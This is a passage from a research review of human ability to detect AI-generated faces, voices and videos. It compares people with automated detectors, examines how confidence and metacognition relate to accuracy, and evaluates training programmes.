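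The researchers also averaged many people's answers to each video. These averaged answers were about as accurate as the model's, but people and the model made different kinds of mistakes. This may be partly because people use specialised face-perception skills. When Groh and colleagues altered the videos to disrupt normal face perception, people's scores fell while the model's mostly did not.

People and the detection model make different mistakes, so each could in principle correct the other. Participants judged a video, saw the model's estimate of how likely it was to be fake, and could then change their answer. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) gives their accuracy as 66% before seeing the estimate and 73% after. Correct estimates could lead people to fix wrong answers, but wrong estimates often made people less accurate. The seven-point gain already includes these losses, and a detector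 that is wrong more often could eliminate it.

*Diverse Misinformation* also reports that the model was 65% accurate. That figure probably comes from a different set of videos, because most participants should have beaten a model that scored only 65% on the videos they saw.

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 newer detectors. Half the people judged videos from DF40, a standard collection based on YouTube footage with clearly visible faces. The other half judged phone recordings of people doing everyday things at home, such as drinking coffee, and face-swapped versions of them. The table shows accuracy for individuals and for pooled answers.

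| | DF40 | Home recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Pooled people | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Pooled detectors | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors pooled | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Each person judged 60 of the 1,000 videos in a collection. Pooling therefore combined only about six human opinions per video, but it still raised accuracy by more than 14 points. The method gave more weight to people who had done well on other videos, so it needs some videos already known to be real or fake. Adding detectors helped on DF40 but not on the home recordings.

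This comparison is less demanding than the 2022 one because it sets the average person against the average detector rather than the best one. Still, 95 detectors together reached only 61% on the home recordings. People erred mostly by accepting deepfakes as real, and detectors by flagging real videos as fake.

In *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people did no better than guessing on pictures of faces made by StyleGAN2 but outperformed the detection software on deepfake video. The software was up to 97% accurate on the pictures, according to the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026). The type of fake may matter as much as the movement in video, because StyleGAN2 generates a whole face, whereas deepfake videos often put one person's face on another's body.

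Detection also depends heavily on the quality of the individual video. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people detected 71% of "easy" deepfake videos but only 25% of "very difficult" ones. In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies and found that neither people nor automated detectors were consistently better.

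### Words, sound and picture in political speeches

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, measured how much the words, sound and picture each help people spot fakes. They used 32 short speeches attributed to Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated. To make the fakes, they wrote scripts, recorded voice actors reading them, and lip-synced real footage of the two men to the recordings.

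In the first experiment, 501 participants judged each speech in one of seven formats, from a transcript to video with sound and subtitles. They knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each one. In a later experiment, 1,006 participants judged fakes with improved visuals and text-to-speech voices trained on the two presidents. The table shows accuracy in the four main formats.

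| Format | Fakes voiced by actors | Fakes with text-to-speech |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Audio only | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

The way the politicians spoke helped people spot fakes much more than their supposed words, which helped little. Accuracy across formats followed the same order in a less controlled run of the first experiment with 41,313 website visitors, although it was only 43% for transcripts. Video with sound was the easiest format to judge in every version, contrary to the common worry that fakes are most convincing as video.

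An actor recorded every fake voice, so the 81% accuracy for audio doesn't measure how well people detect synthetic speech. It shows that people can usually tell two of the most familiar speakers in the United States from an impersonator. Accuracy on audio was 16 points lower in a later experiment that used text-to-speech. Some of that drop may have other causes, since participants in that experiment did not get feedback or know how many speeches were fake.

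A separate experiment isolated the effect of the voice. Each of 302 participants saw some deepfakes with an actor's voice and others with a synthetic voice, all with the same improved pictures. They detected 83% of the deepfakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic voice. The 11-point difference is good evidence that better synthetic audio makes video deepfakes harder to spot, though the drop was statistically reliable for only 5 of the 16 speeches when the researchers analyzed each one separately.

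Convincing video also makes a false voice more believable. Groh and colleagues combined real footage of a politician with either the politician's own voice or an actor reading the same words. Participants attributed the voice to an actor 55% of the time when they heard the sound alone and 45% of the time when they also saw the video. Accuracy was about 80% either way, so the video changed their bias towards answering "actor" more than their ability to tell the voices apart. Flawless video in a future deepfake might therefore make an imperfect voice more believable.

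All these participants knew they were looking for fakes. In the last experiment, Groh and colleagues instead asked 200 people what came to mind after each speech. They voiced suspicion about 32% of the deepfake videos and 6% of the real ones. For audio alone the figures were 13% and 9%, so synthetic voices raised hardly more suspicion than real ones. *Diverse Misinformation* found only 51% accuracy on face-swapped videos among viewers who had not been told to look for deepfakes, 15 points lower than among participants in the 2022 experiment. People probably catch fewer deepfakes in daily life than most experiments suggest.

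### Video from newer generators

Tests of fully generated video are fewer and more recent. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI-generated ones, all silent and about ten seconds long. Overall accuracy was 60%. Participants detected 79% of clips animated from a still image but only 43% of those generated from text. They detected 49% of "outpainted" clips, in which a model extends real footage beyond the edges of the frame, and judged 64% of the real clips to be real.

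These figures do not show that animating a picture is less convincing than starting from text, because each technique used a different generator: Google's Veo 3 for text, Lightricks' LTX Video for still images and Alibaba's Wan VACE for outpainting. The study also used only six clips per technique, which designers had picked as their best. Playing the clips without sound removed one possible source of mistakes, since Veo 3 can also generate speech and background noise.

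In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants answered "AI-generated" for 36% of real clips and about 57% of synthetic ones, or roughly 47% of all clips. These percentages suggest that participants were not biased towards assuming that videos were synthetic, although the paper concludes that they were. Participants were more suspicious of real landscapes and other natural scenes, accepting only 48% of them as real.

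In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected far more judgements. They took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies and gave the first frame of each, with a text prompt, to nine image-to-video generators. A propagandist could do the same with a news photograph. Twenty reviewers then labelled the real clips and about 16,000 generated ones as "real", "generated" or "uncertain", with three reviewers per clip.

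The reviewers correctly labelled 60.3% of the generated clips and 71.9% of the real ones. These scores are not directly comparable with those from a forced choice because the reviewers could answer "uncertain", though they did so only about 5% to 6% of the time. Without those answers, the scores are 64% for generated clips and 76% for real ones, or about 70% if the two are weighted equally. The reviewers may have been better than the public, since each judged about 2,700 clips on average.

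Detection varied widely by generator. Reviewers caught an average of 68.6% of clips from open-source generators, but 52.9% of those from closed commercial ones. Kling and Seedance 2.0 were the hardest to detect, at 45.1% and 40.7%, while the rate for the open-source OmniWeaving was 75.8%. All 20 reviewers did worse on the closed generators, so a few careless people cannot explain the gap.

All of these generators animated a still image, the technique that was easiest to detect in Sarfraz and colleagues' test. Reviewers caught only 64.6% of clips from LTX, which is in the same family as the generator behind the 79% result in that test. Image-to-video is therefore not inherently easy to spot, and the 79% probably reflects the particular generator and clips used.

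To find the most deceptive clips, Liang and colleagues also had two more reviewers examine the 1,080 generated clips that all three original reviewers had called real, and 633 fooled both. About half of those 633 came from Kling and Seedance 2.0. As with hand-picked portraits, the average detection rate may overstate people's chances of spotting fakes from someone who publishes only the most convincing ones.

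## Do people know when they are fooled, and does training help?

A confident mistake can do more harm than a hesitant one, because people who feel sure about a profile picture or a phone call have no reason to check it some other way. Researchers ask participants how confident they are after each answer and compare the ratings with whether the answers were right. Metacognitive insight is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy.

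### Confidence about deepfake videos

Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in *Fooled twice*, showed 210 people 16 videos of unknown actors, each about ten seconds long. The videos came from a collection that was especially difficult for AI detectors. Each video had a real and a deepfake version, and participants saw only one of the two, so that they watched eight real videos and eight fakes. Participants knew that half were fake and had to pass a comprehension check before starting.

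Participants were right 57.6% of the time, with a d′ of 0.48. They answered "authentic" 67.4% of the time, so they accepted about 75% of the real videos and caught only 40% of the deepfakes. Fourteen people answered "authentic" for every video. Participants may have carried over an expectation from daily life, where most videos are real, even though they knew it did not apply here.

Two of the three groups had an extra reason to try hard. One read a warning about the harm deepfakes can do, and the other could win £3 if a randomly chosen answer was right. Scores barely differed, averaging 9.3 correct answers out of 16 with the warning, 9.2 with the payment and 9.1 with neither. More than three quarters of all participants rated their motivation at 6 or 7 out of 7, which left little room to raise it. The warning also described the dangers of deepfakes rather than teaching people to recognise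 them. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* likewise concludes that warning labels don't help people see the flaws for themselves.

After each video, participants in Köbis and colleagues' experiment estimated their chance of being right, from 50% to 100%. Their estimates averaged about 78%, roughly 20 percentage points above their accuracy. Confidence also varied little with difficulty. Accuracy on individual videos ranged from 47% to 78%, while average confidence stayed between 74% and 83%.

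The scale exaggerates this gap somewhat. Nobody could give an estimate below 50%, so when someone is just guessing, errors in their estimates can only push the average up. At the end, participants also guessed how many videos they had judged correctly and earned £0.50 if they were within one. They still overestimated, but the effect was small (about 0.18 of a standard deviation). The overconfidence seems real, but its size depends a lot on how researchers ask about it.

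People with lower scores tended to overestimate themselves more (a correlation of −0.475 between score and overconfidence). This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, but Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that a low score automatically leaves more room for overconfidence, because they measured it as the estimated score minus the actual score.

### Confidence about faces and voices

Miller and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing errors directly with confidence. Among their 124 participants, people who made more errors on AI faces tended to be more confident (r = 0.385), whereas people who made more errors on photographs tended to be less confident (r = −0.235). Response bias could produce both results. A person who often answers "human" makes more mistakes on AI faces and fewer on photographs, so the correlations could simply mean that confident people gave that answer more often.

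A second measure, meta-d′, is less open to this objection. It shows whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, whatever their general level of confidence. Meta-d′ was negative for 59% of participants, who tended to be surer of their wrong answers. Meta-d′ and d′ were both negative for 51% of participants and both positive for only 18%.

Misread cues would explain this combination. If people take good proportions as a sign of a real human, they will confidently call a very well-proportioned AI face human and be less sure about a less well-proportioned one. The faces with the strongest cues would then lead to both the most mistakes and the most confidence.

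People had better insight into their own accuracy in Ivory and colleagues' experiment, at least for faces. The 172 participants, aged 18 to 30, judged 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them synthetic. A diffusion model generated the synthetic faces, and the recorded and cloned voices came from Lavan and colleagues.

| | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Real items judged real | 74% | 56% |
| Synthetic items judged real | 43% | 49% |
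| Accuracy | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| d′ | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.79 |
| Insight (0.5 means none) | 0.59 | 0.48 |

(Ivory and colleagues publish the first two rows as shares of all trials, so their figures are half as large.) The insight score is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. For voices it was slightly but reliably below 0.5, which Ivory and colleagues interpret to mean that people were often surer when they were wrong. Yet average confidence for voices was slightly higher for right answers (3.83) than for wrong ones (3.74). The two results conflict and both are tiny, so the safest conclusion is that listeners had almost no insight into when they were right.

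Participants were as confident about voices as about faces, although they were much less accurate with voices. People who were confident about one were usually confident about the other, with confidence in faces accounting for 66% of the variation in confidence in voices. Confidence therefore seems to reflect a person's general tendency to be confident more than their accuracy.

Skill with faces, by contrast, accounted for only 2% of the variation in skill with voices, and the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.053). Ivory and colleagues conclude that detection ability may be specific to each medium. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because each person heard only 20 real and 20 cloned voices. With so few, chance alone would give the d′ scores a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the observed figure was 0.45. Most of the differences between listeners were therefore probably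 noise, which could hide a moderate link between the two skills. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that someone who is good at spotting fake faces can also judge voices.

### Are some people better at it?

Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, and some police forces use them to identify suspects. *Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are also better at spotting AI-generated faces. In the study, 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated volunteers with above-average face skills viewed 200 White faces, half of them synthetic. The super-recognisers averaged 57.3% accuracy and the volunteers 50.7% (Dolan, 2026, *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*). Dunn and colleagues put the super-recognisers' advantage over a more typical sample at 15%. If that means percentage points, that sample would have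 scored about 42%, close to the result of Miller and colleagues' replication.

Super-recognisers were also more likely to be right when they felt confident, which was not true of the volunteers. They tended to treat very average-looking faces as synthetic, whereas the volunteers often assumed that older-looking faces were real. Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers raised accuracy further, but combining the volunteers' answers did not. Pooling cancels random errors only when a group leans towards the right answer, which the volunteers did not.

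The super-recognisers' advantage is modest. Some of the volunteers outperformed super-recognisers, according to *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), a statement from Dunn's university, UNSW in Sydney. The advantage may also be limited to still pictures, because an earlier experiment with deepfake videos found no difference between super-recognisers and other people.

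### Teaching people to look for artefacts

Training can raise the detection rate by making people better at telling real items from fake ones (measured by d′), or just by making them more suspicious, so that they reject more real items as well.

In Nightingale and Farid's second experiment, 219 new participants received a lesson on common artefacts and feedback after each answer. They averaged 59% accuracy, compared with 48.2% in the first experiment. Half the faces were real, so suspicion alone could not have lifted accuracy well above 50%, and these participants must have learned something. For an unbiased person, 59% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.46. Because participants received both the lesson and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects.

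Other lessons in spotting artefacts have had mixed results. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 184 people to training or no training. Afterwards, the trained group was only 2.8 points more accurate than the control group. It had become better at spotting synthetic faces but worse at recognising real ones. Chen and colleagues (2025) found a larger gain of nearly 20 points on GAN faces, but a loss of 5 points on photographs. Bray and colleagues (2023) tried labelled examples, written advice, and advice with reminders, and none produced a significant improvement.

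Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, measured d′ and bias. In about five minutes of training, participants saw six synthetic faces with labelled flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, then judged ten faces with feedback and looked at the flaws again. The synthetic faces in the test came from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. Separate groups of people took the test with and without training.

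| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants: detection rate | 31% | 51% |
| Ordinary participants: d′ | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers: detection rate | 41% | 64% |
| Super-recognisers: d′ | 0.02 | 0.74 |

The training changed both sensitivity and bias. Untrained participants leaned towards answering "real", while trained participants had no measurable lean, so part of the rise in the detection rate came from greater suspicion. But sensitivity (d′) also rose, by similar amounts in ordinary participants and super-recognisers. With training, ordinary participants went from below chance to chance level, and only super-recognisers did better than chance.

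Training still helped in a second experiment, which ruled out response bias by showing a real and a synthetic face side by side. Accuracy was 42% without training and 48% with it for ordinary participants, and 54% and 64% for super-recognisers. Gray and colleagues did not test whether the improvement lasted, and they expect this kind of training to become less useful as generators leave fewer artefacts.

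Stockner and colleagues pooled studies that tried to improve detection and found an average accuracy of 62.2%, compared with Diel and colleagues' overall average of 55.5%. Accuracy depends heavily on the items in each test, so the difference between these averages does not show how much training helps.

### Training people to judge the whole face

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, taught people to look at a face's overall qualities instead of its flaws. The method builds on Miller and colleagues' finding that ratings of such qualities can separate StyleGAN2 faces from photographs. Participants saw faces labelled "human" or "AI" and rated each for distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The researchers didn't tell them how to use these qualities, so they had to learn from the examples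 which ones suggested an AI face. The training takes about half an hour, according to The Martlet's *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans*.

Miller and colleagues' untrained participants had used only two of the six qualities correctly, attractiveness and symmetry, so people had a good deal to learn.

All 45 participants improved after training, and average accuracy nearly doubled. The test faces had not appeared in the training, so participants could not have succeeded by memorising pictures. A separate control study ruled out the possibility that people improved just by taking the test twice. An online replication in Canada found a similar improvement.

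The figure that doubled may be the share of synthetic faces people caught, rather than their overall accuracy on real and synthetic faces. *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* (MacLaurin, 2026) gives the increase as "nearly 30 per cent". This fits a near-doubling only if it means percentage points and people started at around a third. Untrained people usually catch about a third of StyleGAN faces, but their overall accuracy is usually above 40%. People could also catch more synthetic faces by becoming more suspicious of all faces.

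Suspicion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Participants' confidence matched their accuracy only after training, and people who merely started answering "AI" more often would have no reason to be surer of their right answers. The best participants also achieved near-perfect detection. Training therefore probably raised d′ substantially, and the programme is the most promising of those tested on faces.

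Dawel and colleagues argue that a face's overall qualities may be a more durable guide than artefacts because they reflect biases inherent in generative AI, but they have not yet tested this on generators other than StyleGAN. In the Australian National University statement *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says the training works on StyleGAN faces and the next step is to find out whether it generalises.

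StyleGAN2 faces are less distinctive than photographs, but Ivory and colleagues' participants thought the diffusion faces would stand out in a crowd slightly more than the real ones (3.18 against 3.05 out of 5). Such a generator could therefore mislead people who had learned to suspect forgettable faces. The other qualities might still help, and a test on diffusion faces would show whether they do.

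Dawel's team is also still working on making the benefits last. The best evidence on how long benefits can last comes from a different programme, which combines instructions about useful visual features with practice on examples. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* (Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman, 2024) tested it in four experiments with 661 people. Untrained participants did worse than chance on StyleGAN2 faces, while trained participants did better than chance, even 20 days later. Going from below to above chance requires a rise in d′, so this programme also did more than make people suspicious.

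### Intelligence analysts and diffusion images

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested training with more varied pictures. Thirty-two US government analysts judged photographs and diffusion images of people, from close-up portraits to candid group scenes. Between two rounds of 40 images, an expert gave a 30-minute talk on signs of AI generation, including anatomical mistakes, plastic-looking textures, objects that could not work and impossible shadows. The talk used 50 AI images and 7 real ones. The real ones had flaws from ordinary causes such as compression, to show that a flaw does not prove an image is synthetic.

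Half the analysts saw image set A before the talk and set B after it, and the other half saw them in the reverse order. Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 points from a baseline of 72%, with a 14-point gain on real images and a nonsignificant 4-point gain on AI images. The gain on real images would be unusual, since artefact training tends to make people worse at recognising real pictures.

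However, these figures appear to measure something other than the effect of training. They come from a regression term that subtracts one group's improvement from the other's. Both groups attended the talk, so its effect cancels out, and what remains mainly reflects the difference in difficulty between the two sets. The effect of training is the change in accuracy on the same set, which the published coefficients also give:

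| | Set A, before | Set A, after | Set B, before | Set B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 72% | 78% | 68% | 73% |
| Real images | 67% | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| AI images | 78% | 87% | 77% | 84% |

By this calculation, accuracy rose by about 5.5 points overall, about 3 on real images and 8 on AI images. The paper's signal detection analysis supports the smaller figures. Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), and answers shifted slightly, but not significantly, towards "AI-generated". A gain mostly on real images would have shifted answers towards "real".

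The training therefore seems to have improved d′ without making analysts reject more photographs, a better outcome than in several of the face experiments. The many examples may have helped, as may the warning that real images can have flaws too. But no group took both tests without training, so practice may account for some of the gain. Kamali and colleagues also retested the analysts only immediately after the talk.
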